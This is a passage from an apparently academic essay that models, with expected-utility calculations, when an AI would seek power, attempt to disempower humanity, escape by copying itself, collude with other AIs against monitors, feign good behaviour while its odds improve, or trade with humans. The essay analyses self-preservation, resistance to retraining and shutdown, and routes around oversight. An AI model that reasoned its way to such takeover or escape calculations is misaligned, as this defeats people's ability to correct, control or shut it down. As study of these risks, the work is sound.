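Wiblin asks whether becoming very good at chemistry takes general intelligence or the study of chemistry. Shah replies that general reasoning techniques help, but that it makes sense to specialize when doing so gives the larger gain, for example if general techniques would improve performance by one percentage point and specialized ones by 20.

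Shah's figures are hypothetical and cover only one field. Someone who had to work in fifty fields might gain one point in each from the general techniques, for a total of 50, compared with 20 from specializing in chemistry. A general means can therefore be a poor choice for any single job and still be worth acquiring for an agent that will use it often enough.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite both Drexler and Shah for the benefits of specialization. Drexler and Shah mainly discuss which systems people will build, so their views give only limited support to the objection about usefulness. However, Drexler's remarks about translation, and to some extent Shah's about investment, also concern how an agent should pursue its goal.

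### General-purpose agents in practice

When Drexler wrote his report, developers usually trained a separate network for each task. Companies have since trained large models on broad data and adapted them to many uses. General-purpose agents built on these models now write software, search the web and operate other programs. Training one of these models is expensive, but its developer can spread the cost over everything the model does. Drexler described similar savings for self-driving cars, where thousands of vehicles contribute experience to one training process and share its cost. He didn't expect such savings to favor a single model for many jobs.

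Researchers now test how well agents do when nobody adapts them to each new setting. One such study, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), describes earlier work by Bandel and colleagues, who compared five agent designs and five underlying models on six benchmarks. It reports that among closed-source systems, the choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of agent design did, though the design still mattered. This is roughly what one would expect if much of an agent's ability carries over from one task to another.

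Specialists haven't disappeared, however. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), researchers give a general agent access to specialist models. Some of these outperform the language model that the agent runs on, and others have fallen behind it. The agent has to work out which is which, because neither always using the specialist nor always ignoring it works well on all four of the test tasks. Where the specialist is better, the researchers measure how much of the gap the agent closes:

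share of gap closed = (S − B)/(R − B)

B is the language model's score on its own, R is the specialist's score and S is the agent's. If those scores were 60, 80 and 75, the agent would have closed three quarters of the gap between the language model and the specialist. Specialists that work this way add to what the general agent can do rather than replace it.

Specialization can also reappear within a group of agents. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), one agent looks up company filings in EDGAR, a US government database, and another runs targeted web searches. As their instructions evolved, both agents stayed narrow but became much more exacting. The EDGAR agent's instructions, for example, came to require the right company, type of filing and fiscal period. A generalist with all the tools had to handle every agent's concerns at once. But these specialists are narrow largely because of their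 instructions and tools, which are much easier to change than a trained network.

So far, Drexler looks wrong about the incentives to build general systems, although his picture of systems made from specialized parts has held up better. His point about small goals also still holds, because an agent with broad abilities can have a goal as limited as booking a flight. The spread of general-purpose agents means that we can't count on narrow systems to replace them, but it doesn't show that such agents would gain by seeking power. That depends on whether gathering general means would serve an agent's goal better than working on the goal directly.

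### When it pays to grow first

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows what this comparison turns on. An agent starts with one unit of resources. In each period it can either increase its resources by 5 percent or use them to produce something it wants, such as digits of pi, in proportion to how much it has. If it grows for k periods out of T and then produces for the rest, its total output is:

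output = 1.05ᵏ × (T − k)

With 10 periods, producing throughout yields 10. Growing for one period first yields 1.05 × 9 = 9.45, and growing for longer yields even less. With 100 periods, producing throughout yields 100, but growing for 80 periods and then producing for 20 yields about 991.

Suppose the agent has m periods left. One more period of growth makes its later output 5 percent higher but uses up one of those periods, so it is worthwhile only if:

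1.05 × (m − 1) > m

This is true when m is greater than 21. For a growth rate g, the agent should keep growing as long as it has more than 1 + 1/g periods left, so the best plan changes a great deal with the rate:

| Growth per period | Best output over 10 periods | Best output over 100 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 (never grow) | 100 (never grow) |
| 5% | 10 (never grow) | about 991 (grow for 80) |
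| 20% | about 12.4 (grow for 5) | about 166 million (grow for 95) |

At 5 percent, the agent with 10 periods would produce more if someone gave it extra resources, but collecting them itself is not the best use of its time. Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent and what it will pursue therefore applies even to this agent, which has no scruples and only one goal.

Bounded goals can also favor growing first if they are large enough. An agent that needs 20 units of output should start producing immediately. One that needs 500 would take 500 periods that way, but only 86 if it grew for 65 periods and then produced for 21. Building a bridge is more like the larger goal than translating a letter is, since even someone who wants only one bridge may do well to buy cranes first.

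After 80 periods of growth, the agent with 100 periods has about 50 times its starting resources. Many companies have grown that much without threatening anyone's control over the future. The model therefore explains why a patient agent would accumulate resources, but not why it would take them from humanity. Such an agent would have a reason to do that only if peaceful growth were too slow or ran into a limit, and seizing resources were worth the risk.

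### Pursuing both kinds of means

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that an agent may seek power even if power isn't the best means to its goal. Drinking water may be the most important thing people do to stay alive, but they also do other, less effective things to stay healthy. Similarly, an AGI that could do enough things at once might use the most effective means to its goal and also seek power, as long as power helped it further.

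The comparison with water works because people soon have enough of it. After a few glasses, another does nothing for their health, and they might as well go for a walk. Some direct work also stops being useful after a certain amount. If a hundred copies of an AI are already working on a proof, one more may contribute almost nothing, so sending it to look for more computers instead would barely slow the work.

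Calculating pi is different because it can use every available processor. If the agent diverts some of them to seeking power, it loses digits now, which makes sense only if it gains more later. This is the choice between growth and production again. Letting the agent in the model split its resources between the two in each period wouldn't improve its best result, because each unit it diverts to growth has the same effect on present and future production as any other. With more than 21 periods left, it should put everything into growth, and with fewer, everything into production.

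Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also suggest that an agent might not have to choose between working on its goal and seeking power. These are rough categories, and an AGI may find a course of action, among the many open to it, that does both. For example, a company that sells a good product is doing its job and earning money to expand with. If producing in the model also increased the agent's resources by 5 percent per period, the agent would produce about 12.6 units in 10 periods and about 2,610 in 100. Over the 100 periods, its resources would grow more than 130-fold without it ever stopping production to gather them.

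Drexler describes a similar pattern across whole economies, which he calls a tropism, by analogy with the way plants grow toward light. AI systems typically acquire resources by providing services that people value, though he notes that they can also do so by theft or fraud. They avoid being scrapped by being useful and not disrupting their own operation. Nobody has to plan this accumulation, and a system pursuing only its current task could end up with a lot of resources.

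An agent can more easily find actions that both advance its goal directly and gain it moderate power than ones that do so while gaining it extreme power. Serving customers well brings in money, but few services are best provided by disempowering the customers. Working on the goal and gaining power overlap more when people obstruct the goal, because taking control of something they could use against the agent may be the most direct way to achieve it.

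An OpenAI experiment described in Crawford's essay shows how this can happen in a contest. Two agents hid and two others looked for them in a simulated space with boxes and ramps, over tens of millions of games. The hiders learned to block the doorways with boxes. The seekers learned to climb over the walls using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place. In the most advanced strategy, the hiders locked everything at the start so that the seekers had nothing to use.

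Carlsmith takes the experiment as evidence that AI systems can discover that acquiring resources is useful. Crawford answers that the hiders left the ramps alone until the seekers learned to use them, though he admits that a more intelligent agent might have thought further ahead. The hiders' behavior fits the view that agents work directly on their goals and take control of resources when doing so becomes part of that work. An AI that didn't expect people to interfere with its goal would have no similar reason to take control of anything they could use.

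### When time, computing power or secrecy runs short

The opportunity cost of an action is the value of the best alternative the agent gives up. Crawford appeals to it when he says that building fortresses around a button would be a terrible investment. An agent can ignore opportunity cost only if it has plenty of everything the action uses up.

An AI can save time by running copies of itself in parallel, but the copies need computing power. A system running on its developer's computers has a limited supply, so each copy that tries to gain influence leaves less for the task. However, a system that is short of computing power also has the most to gain from getting more. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the effort produces results and how long the system can use what it gets.

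If an AI is seeking power that people don't want it to have, running more copies doesn't help it stay hidden, because each additional attempt gives people another chance to notice. Suppose that, in the model with 100 periods and 5 percent growth, people have a 1 percent chance in each period of growth of catching the agent and shutting it down for good. The agent should still grow first, for about 74 periods, although it has less than an even chance of getting through them. Its expected output is about 457, compared with 991 when there is no risk of being caught. If the risk is 5 percent per period, growing shrinks its expected resources, so it should produce from the start.

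If people catch an AI secretly seeking power, they may also stop it from working on its goal. The comparison with drinking water fails here, because going for a walk doesn't usually put anyone's water supply at risk. For the AI, the attempt has to be worth more than everything it could have achieved by carrying on with its work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think an AGI sufficiently superior to humans would lose little by trying, because disempowering humanity should be easy for it.

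## The costs and benefits of disempowering humanity

How much an AI would lose by trying to disempower humanity depends on what would happen if it failed, and on what it would have had if it had never tried. Let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds. Let S be the value of success to the AI, F the value of failure, and N the value of not trying. An AI that maximizes expected utility has reason to try if:

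p × S + (1 − p) × F > N

As long as success is better than failure, this is true when p is greater than:

p* = (N − F)/(S − F)

This is the break-even probability, the chance of success above which trying is better than not trying.

### Break-even probabilities for three goals

The threshold, saturating and linear goals described earlier have very different break-even probabilities. Suppose the AI has moderate resources if it doesn't try, a million times as much if it succeeds, and nothing if it fails. F is then 0, so the break-even probability is N divided by S. The last column adds a 20 percent risk that, if the AI doesn't try, people will shut it down or replace it before it achieves anything.

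| Goal | N | S | Break-even probability | With a 20% risk of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Saturating | 0.990 | almost 1 | about 0.99 | about 0.79 |
| Linear | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0000008 |

If there is a risk of shutdown, even the AI with the threshold goal should attempt a takeover when its chance of success is above 80 percent. It still has no use for the extra resources, but it has reason to avoid being shut down. An easy goal therefore makes an AI safe only if the AI expects to be able to achieve that goal without a takeover. The minimum chance of success for the linear AI hardly changes, because it already had reason to try at almost any odds.

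The risk of shutdown matters much less for short tasks. An AI that needs a minute to translate a letter will almost certainly finish before anyone replaces it. The calculation also assumes that a takeover would make the AI completely safe. If the AI still faced a 20 percent risk afterwards, perhaps from a rival AI, S would fall by a fifth as well, and the saturating goal's figure would rise back to 0.99.

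Failure might not leave the AI with nothing. If people caught it but kept using it under tighter restrictions, failure might be worth 0.5 to it. With the 20 percent risk of shutdown, the saturating goal's figure would then fall from 0.79 to 0.58. If failure were worse than having nothing, with a value of −1, the figure would rise to about 0.90.

The inequality compares a takeover with only one alternative, but an AI would usually have others. Suppose the AI with the saturating goal could secretly copy itself to an outside computer, with a 95 percent chance of success. Success would cut its risk of shutdown from 20 percent to 2 percent, but it would lose everything if people caught it. Copying itself is worth 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.990, or about 0.92, compared with 0.79 for doing nothing. A takeover would now need about a 92 percent chance of success to be the best option. Being able to copy itself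 therefore gives the AI less reason to disempower humanity, but a good reason to escape.

### What an AI would gain and what it would risk

An AI that had disempowered humanity could use the energy, land and factories that people use now. Nobody could switch it off, give it different goals, or build a rival. If people are likely to interfere, this safety is useful for almost any goal that takes a long time to achieve, even an easy one that doesn't need the extra resources.

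However, planning and carrying out a takeover takes effort, and people might notice the preparations. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that people would plausibly retaliate against an AI that used force, for example by trying to shut it down. They would have help from the AI systems they still controlled, which might narrow the gap between people and the attacker even if they were less sophisticated than it. If several powerful systems were competing, people might also ally with some of them against others.

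Some of these costs matter less than they seem to, because the AI stands to gain so much that it could lose most of it and still have reason to try. Suppose a war would destroy 90 percent of the resources the AI hoped to win. It would still end up with 100,000 times as much as it had before. The loss would hardly matter to the AI with the saturating goal, and the linear AI's break-even probability would rise only from one in a million to one in 100,000. The same is true if the AI has to share the resources equally with nine others.

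Losing human help could matter much more. People currently build the chips, run the power stations and repair the cables that AI systems depend on. Suppose an AI without this help could use only a twentieth of the resources it has now. For both the saturating and the linear goal, success would then be worse than not trying, so neither AI would have a reason to try, whatever its chance of success. (If the saturating AI also faced the 20 percent risk of shutdown, it would have a reason to try, but only if its chance of success were above 95 percent.) This protection weakens as robots and automated factories take over the work, and it ends when AI systems no longer need people.

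### How easy a takeover would have to be

In a 2024 paper, Dung argued that the costs of disempowering humanity wouldn't deter a sufficiently superior AGI, because the benefits would be very high and the task should be easy for such a system, and therefore not costly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung repeat this argument, which they call informal, in reply to the objection about costs. They think a sufficiently intelligent system would plausibly be more powerful than humanity, especially if it had robots.

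Bales describes how AI systems could get into such a position. They might outperform people in many fields, and might outnumber them because companies would have built AI into phones, cars and computers. Armies and financial markets would already rely on these systems. If the systems could coordinate, they might be able to seize more power. Bales considers this possible but says the case for it is far from decisive.

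If a takeover is easy enough, the costs of failure hardly matter, because failure is so unlikely. But how easy it has to be depends on how much the AI would gain. When failure is worth nothing, the condition for trying can also be written as:

1 − p < (S − N)/S

The left side is the chance of failure, and the right side is the share of the value of success that the AI would miss by not trying. For the saturating goal, this share is about 1 percent. An AI whose 32 paperclips were already in a drawer might gain only one part in a million, so a takeover would be worth attempting only if the chance of failure were below one in a million. A takeover with a 99.9 percent chance of success would be easy by ordinary standards, but it would still not be worth attempting for this AI.

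Dung's argument works well for open-ended goals that are close to linear. For easy goals, the benefits of disempowering humanity are not very high unless people threaten the AI's ability to achieve them, and the takeover would have to be almost perfectly safe to be worthwhile.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume that their AGI could dominate humanity, which removes most of the costs from their argument. An AI that would probably win, but might not, would have to consider those costs. It would also have to rely on its own estimate of its chances, which could be wrong. Nobody has ever taken over the world, so the AI would have no record of past attempts to learn from and no safe way to practice. It might overestimate its chances and fail, or underestimate them and never make an attempt that would have succeeded.

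### Having resources and pursuing them

Sharadin objects that an argument for seeking extreme resources can't rest on how useful they would be to have. He would happily own many millions of dollars, for example, but he would rather not pursue them. Extreme resources are usually harder to get than moderate ones, and trying to get them can go wrong in more devastating ways. So even if having them would help an AI achieve an open-ended goal, it doesn't follow that pursuing them would.

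Having extreme resources is better if S is greater than N, but pursuing them is better only if p × S + (1 − p) × F is greater than N. Sharadin is right that the first condition can be true when the second is false, and arguments for instrumental convergence often establish only the first.

How much this helps depends on the goal. Suppose an AI's utility is the logarithm (to base 10) of its resources. It has 1,000 units now, would have a million if it took over, and would have one if it failed. These amounts are worth 3, 6 and 0, so the AI breaks even at a 50 percent chance of success. It would always like more resources, but it has no reason to attempt a takeover with a 40 percent chance of success. Sharadin's point therefore applies to some open-ended goals as well as to easy ones.

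This argument applies much less to an AI with a linear goal, because such an AI would accept very long odds. The difficulty of disempowering humanity wouldn't be enough to deter it, though it might still have a better option, such as growing peacefully or waiting until its chances improve.

### Carlsmith's conditions for going rogue

In a later essay, Carlsmith writes that people often leave the idea of instrumental convergence too vague, as he did in some earlier work. An AI might have *some* reason to seek power because of one thing it wants, but what it does depends on all its options and motives. He therefore sets out the conditions under which an AI would "go rogue", meaning seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended.

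Some of these conditions concern the AI's ability to plan. It has to be able to compare plans and choose between them, and its behavior has to come from that process. A language model might be able to write a good plan even if planning doesn't produce its own output. The AI also has to stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and going rogue has to be among the options it considers.

The AI also has to care at least a little about what happens in the world, and over a long enough period to get power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might have a use for more computers but no time to hack into them. Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet or nearly meet these conditions, because people want systems that can run a business or carry out a research project. He is less sure about the time horizon, since many useful tasks are short.

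The remaining condition is that going rogue must be the AI's best option overall. Carlsmith compares the AI's best rogue option with its best non-rogue option, and illustrates the choice with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to give up her normal life and move abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how happy she is with her present life, how much she wants the money under those conditions, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad failure would be.

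Suppose, using invented numbers, that she values getting caught at 0, her present life at 60, and life on the run with the money at 80. She counts lying and stealing as a loss of 10, so success is worth 70 to her. Her break-even probability is 60/70, or about 86 percent, and she stays in her job. If she hated the job and valued her present life at only 30, her break-even probability would be about 43 percent, and she would steal the money. If she valued her present life at 60 but expected a failed attempt to go unnoticed half the time, failure would be worth 30 on average, and her break-even probability would be 75 percent.

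This gives developers several ways to prevent the same behavior. They can make the non-rogue option more attractive, make a rogue plan less likely to succeed, or train the AI to dislike what the plan would require. Carlsmith thinks researchers have concentrated too much on the extremes of building AIs that people could trust with any amount of power and building safeguards that would work against an AI with the worst possible motives. Societies prevent crime partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong, and he expects a similar mixture to remain useful for AI.

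### When takeover is easy by many routes

Carlsmith argues that much of the classic literature can skip this comparison because it assumes a superintelligent AI that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would be unlikely to fail, and if it objected to some methods, it could probably find others. It would then only need to prefer the world after a takeover to the best it could get otherwise, and even a weak form of instrumental convergence makes that plausible. If taking over is harder, or possible only in a few ways, the AI's exact motives and options matter much more.

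He thinks it is "disturbingly plausible", but not obvious, that the first superintelligent AI would be this powerful if AI capabilities increased extremely fast. By the time such an AI appeared, people would have used slightly weaker systems to improve computer security and test ways of monitoring AIs, and other companies would have powerful systems of their own.

But those systems could also become a threat. If a company used one AI to monitor another, the two could cooperate against the company. AIs could also go rogue separately. For example, people might ask one company's AI to help stop another company's, and it might stop following instructions too. Carlsmith thinks that, by default, humanity will end up keeping control only because AIs choose not to take it or because people successfully restrict what AIs can do.

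Other AI systems can raise or lower p. Suppose a takeover needs the help of six out of ten systems. Each might have reason to join if it expected five others to do so, and reason to refuse if it didn't. The ten systems might then rebel together or not at all, depending on what they expected of one another, even if their goals stayed the same. Copies of a single model might cooperate more easily because they are likely to have similar goals, but Carlsmith notes that each copy could want power only for itself.

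Bales adds that even AI systems with limited goals might find takeover attractive if they could form a coalition. If the coalition could easily seize control, each system might do best by signing a binding agreement to take over and then promote every member's goals. He notes that this argument depends on strong assumptions about how powerful the AIs would be and how well they could coordinate.

### Trying now or waiting

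Above the break-even probability, trying is better for an AI than never trying. But the AI can also try later, when it may have more resources, better technology and less need for human help. Even the linear AI, which would rather try at odds of one in 100,000 than never try, has reason to wait if its odds are improving quickly enough to outweigh the risk that people will replace it first.

Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of success today, and that its chance rises over the next four years. If it tries and fails, or people replace it first, it gets nothing. The table shows how likely it is, as of today, both to survive until each date and to succeed then, for three different annual risks of replacement:

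| When it tries | Chance of success if it is still running | 5% annual risk | 20% annual risk | 50% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| In 1 year | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| In 2 years | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| In 3 years | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| In 4 years | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

An AI that cares only about eventually taking control should wait four years if the annual risk is 5 percent, two years if it is 20 percent, and one year if it is 50 percent. If r is the annual risk, it is better to wait one more year than to try now when:

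(1 − r) × (chance of success next year) > chance of success now

Replacing AI systems more often therefore leads to earlier attempts that are less likely to work. In the example, the chance that this AI eventually takes control falls from 53 percent to 15 percent. A failed early attempt could also warn people about the danger. But each replacement might have dangerous goals of its own, so the total risk could fall by less than the table suggests.

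An AI has less reason to act now if it expects the next system to have the same goal, because it loses little when people replace it and can leave the attempt to a successor with better odds. This would give it a reason to influence how people train the next system. But if people's defenses are improving faster than the AI's abilities, its chances will never be better than they are now, so it would do best to try immediately or not at all.

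An AI with an easy goal loses very little by waiting if people let it do its work in the meantime. It may have achieved its goal before a good opportunity to disempower humanity comes. An AI with a linear goal loses more by waiting, but it also has much more to gain from a successful attempt later. If it behaved well in the meantime, that might just be because its chances of success were still improving.

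### How much disempowerment an AI would need

Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI systems might disempower people. *Domination* means having illegitimate power over them, where power over someone is the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach has power over her team, but she doesn't dominate it if the players agree to her decisions and she makes those decisions for their benefit. *Incapacitation* means taking away people's ability to build good everyday lives, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful activities. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilization, and it is the closest of the three to the loss of control in the argument for catastrophe.

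These differences matter because instrumental convergence is mainly about the power to do things. One agent can have that kind of power without taking it from anyone else, as with Tarsney's friends ordering a pizza, and sometimes other people gain too. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do more, but her patients can do more as well. So AI systems gaining power doesn't by itself imply that people will lose it.

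People could still lose power because of how an AI gets or uses resources. It might steal them, or use up a limited supply that people also need. Bales gives two reasons it might also want power over people themselves: it could use their labor, and it could stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor.

An AI would not need to make everyone's life miserable to get people's labor or to protect itself. It could become rich and hire people, and it might be able to protect itself by restricting access to a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. An AI with a limited goal would have little reason to go further and take control of civilization. An AI with a goal covering vast areas and long periods might want as much human work as possible and might treat even minor interference as a threat. It would also have more reason to control where civilization's resources went.

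Bales points out that an AI would want power over people only if its abilities fell within a range he calls the "Goldilocks zone." A weaker AI couldn't control people, and a stronger one would have little use for their labor and little to fear from them. AI capabilities might pass through this zone as they improve, or the zone might not exist, because any system strong enough to control people might also be strong enough to ignore them.

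An AI that could ignore people could still be dangerous to them. It could make the physical world harder for people to live in, and if they were of no use to it, it would have no practical reason to avoid harming them. The AI would benefit from the resources it gained, and people's loss of control would be a side effect.

Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is still speculative. He guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act on the risk. He also argues that the case for disempowerment is most straightforward if force is the best way for an AI to get what it wants from people, but trade could often take fewer resources.

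### Losing control without a takeover

The inequality applies only if an AI chooses whether to attempt a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that humanity could lose control without any AI systems coordinating to seek power. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to function. If machines gradually replaced people in them, these institutions could keep growing even if people fared badly, and the pressures that now protect human influence would weaken. Because human flourishing takes a lot of resources, the paper considers it plausible that the result would be extinction or something similar.

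This argument doesn't require any AI to have a low break-even probability, or even a misaligned goal. According to the paper, making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. An argument that takeover isn't worth attempting therefore doesn't rule out other ways humanity could be disempowered.

A gradual loss of human influence would also change the calculation for an AI considering a takeover. The AI would need less human help and would probably face weaker resistance, so success would be both more valuable and more likely. But it might have less to gain by trying, because people would already be giving it much of what it could have taken by force.

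## Trade and bargaining with humans as the alternative to takeover

An AI that leaves people in charge can still get things from them by trading. In the takeover inequality, trade raises N, the value of not attempting a takeover, so an attempt needs a higher chance of success to be justified. But people can trade only while they have something to sell, and an AI that did every job better than any human might seem to have no reason to hire one.

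Comparative advantage is economists' standard argument for why an AI that outperforms humans could still gain from trading with them. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize in the work for which it gives up less.

### Hiring someone who is worse at everything

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an AI and a human can each spend an hour on designs or on repairs:

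| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | Designs given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Human | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The AI is 20 times faster at repairs, but in the time each repair takes, it could make a whole design. The human could make only a fifth of a design in the time he takes to do a repair, so both are better off if the AI gives him between 0.2 and 1 design per repair. At half a design per repair, an hour of repairs earns the human 2.5 designs, when he could have made only one himself. The AI would have given up five designs to do those repairs, so it gains 2.5 designs from the trade.

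A more capable AI can have even more reason to hire him. If it became ten times better at designing but no better at repairs, it would give up ten designs for each repair it did, so his five repairs would let it make 50 more designs. But if it became ten times better at both, it would still give up only one design per repair. His five repairs would then let it make five more designs, the same as before, while its own output would be ten times as large.

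In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that these gains from trade could give people and AI systems a lasting reason for peace. In one of their examples, an AI wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and is better than people at everything this involves, including maintaining its own servers. Maintenance would take effort away from finding primes, so the AI may do better to have people do it, perhaps in exchange for the formula for a vaccine.

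Since an AI can run many copies of itself, Salib and Goldstein expect it to run short of chips or electricity rather than time. They also think people may stay better than AI systems at a few jobs, such as delicate manual work, for longer than many expect.

### When taking pays better than trading

The human in the example needs food and a place to live. If the AI could make three designs with the land and energy that keep him alive for an hour, but gains only 2.5 designs by trading with him for that hour, it would gain more by replacing him.

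He could offer to work for less. But his five repairs are never worth more than five designs to the AI, so if it could make six designs with his land and energy, it would do better to replace him even if he worked for nothing. The AI would also gain more from replacing him as it improved. If it became ten times better at both jobs, it could presumably make ten times as many designs from the same land and energy, while his repairs would still be worth only five designs.

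Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* responds to the claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. Earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of the energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has about $170 billion, for $77. The fraction is the same, but Arnault's wealth gives him no reason to hand over the money.

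Arnault wouldn't pay you $77 for a cookie, even if he would enjoy it that much, because he can buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, an AI would gain from trading sunlight to people only if they used it to produce more of what the AI wanted than the AI could produce with it. The usual argument from comparative advantage assumes that both workers will continue to exist. Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage didn't save horses from the glue factory when cars arrived, because a horse's work isn't always worth its hay.

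Salib and Goldstein accept that trade has this limit. An AI short of energy would do best to seize the power supply and let people starve. However, people don't need specialized AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips could offer them things it had plenty of, including energy, in exchange. A very capable AI might also overcome an energy shortage by helping to build fusion reactors.

This is plausible for a while, but making chips takes materials, energy and land for factories. Given enough time, an AI could use people's land and energy to make more chips, and it would then be competing with people for those resources.

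Yudkowsky's argument also depends on what the AI wants, since an AI with an easily satisfied goal would have no use for all that sunlight. He replies that companies will keep building more ambitious systems because these make more money. In his example, if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Like the earlier argument from developers' incentives, this gives more reason to expect systems that work hard than systems with open-ended goals.

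Because the Sun supplies so much energy, an AI would have to care about people only a little to spare them. Yudkowsky estimates that 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's body running, which is a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He agrees that a superintelligence could easily provide this, just as Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he liked, but argues that it would have to want to.

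### Why people don't trade with ants

Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, argues in *We Don't Trade with Ants* that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Ants could do useful jobs for us, such as cleaning inside pipes, but we can't tell them what we want or agree on terms with them, whereas an AI could talk to us.

This difference matters because it means an AI could at least make us an offer. But dealing with people would still take some of its time. In the example of designs and repairs, each hour the human works saves the AI only 90 seconds, the time it needs to make 2.5 designs. If explaining and checking the repairs took the AI longer than that, it would do better to make them itself.

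Being able to talk also doesn't make trade more profitable than theft. Europeans and Native Americans talked and traded with each other, but Europeans still took Native Americans' land. Yudkowsky uses the same history to argue that people's labor may be worth less to someone else than the land they live on.

Ants also can't do much to us if we destroy their nest. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), mentions people stepping on ant-hills as a case that models of war don't cover, because the stronger side loses less from fighting as the gap in power grows. If people could inflict heavy losses on an AI that attacked them, it would have a reason to negotiate even if their work was worthless to it.

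### The case for giving AI systems contracts

Salib and Goldstein think people and misaligned AI systems would probably end up fighting under present law. They consider systems of roughly human ability, which would have some chance of winning but could not be sure of it. They count anything that stops an AI from pursuing its goals as an "attack" on it, including shutting it down or retraining it. A company that owns an AI sharing 40 percent of its goals would rather replace it with one sharing 80 percent, and the law lets the company do so. The AI has a reason to prevent this, and to expect governments to side with the company.

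They represent the situation with these payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. So the AI does better by attacking either way, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

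Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might seem more promising. In one version of the model, people still make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500, while they get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by rebelling, and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so neither side has a reason to change.

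But this arrangement is fragile. Suppose a successful attack on a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. To stop the AI from rebelling, people would have to give it more than 1,000, which would leave them with less than 3,000. They would then do better to leave it alone, and it would do better to attack them. People would also be tempted to take the right away later, since every improvement in the AI's treatment leaves them worse off.

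Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations, which are also non-human agents whose goals differ from people's, already have these rights. At present, a company can legally keep anything its AI earns and break any promise it makes to the AI. In Thornley and MacAskill's example of paying an AI to cooperate, the AI sees only a 51 percent chance that people will keep their word. The AI might have more reason to trust them if courts enforced the agreement.

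A contract not to attack would be worthless, because if one side destroyed the other, there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small trades, such as computing time in return for a vaccine. In the model, each of these trades is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence supports the idea that trade encourages peace, but none of these groups could replace the other's workers with copies of themselves.

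### Only future trade gives a reason for peace

In the model, a player that attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned by trading. An actual AI would probably keep its earnings, so only future trades would give it a reason not to attack. It should keep trading if it expects another 10,000 trades, worth 30,000, but attack if it expects only 1,000 more, worth 3,000.

The AI might also care less about trades further in the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of the model and write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But suppose each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, where δ is slightly less than 1. Even an endless series of trades is then worth only:

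3/(1 − δ)

This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, peace is better if the AI discounts the future by less than about 20 percent a year. With one trade a month, the annual rate would have to be below about 0.7 percent. If the rate is higher, no number of trades is enough. Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of agreements, which would make this condition easier to meet but wouldn't remove it.

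A more serious problem is that the model treats victory as a one-time gain while letting trade continue forever. An AI that had defeated humanity could also keep producing things, using the land, energy and factories that people had owned. A fair comparison would therefore weigh what people would add by trading against what the AI could do with their resources, and this same comparison limits the argument from comparative advantage.

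Trade is therefore a strong reason for peace while AI systems still need human help. Once they don't, the gains from trade alone may not be enough to keep the peace. But AI systems would still have to win a war to get people's resources, and the losses each side would expect from fighting give both a separate reason to make a deal.

### Why rational opponents still go to war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. War wastes lives and resources, so both sides should prefer to divide whatever they are fighting over in a way that reflects their strength. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* shows that, as long as war is wasteful, there are settlements both sides prefer to fighting, whatever their chances of winning.

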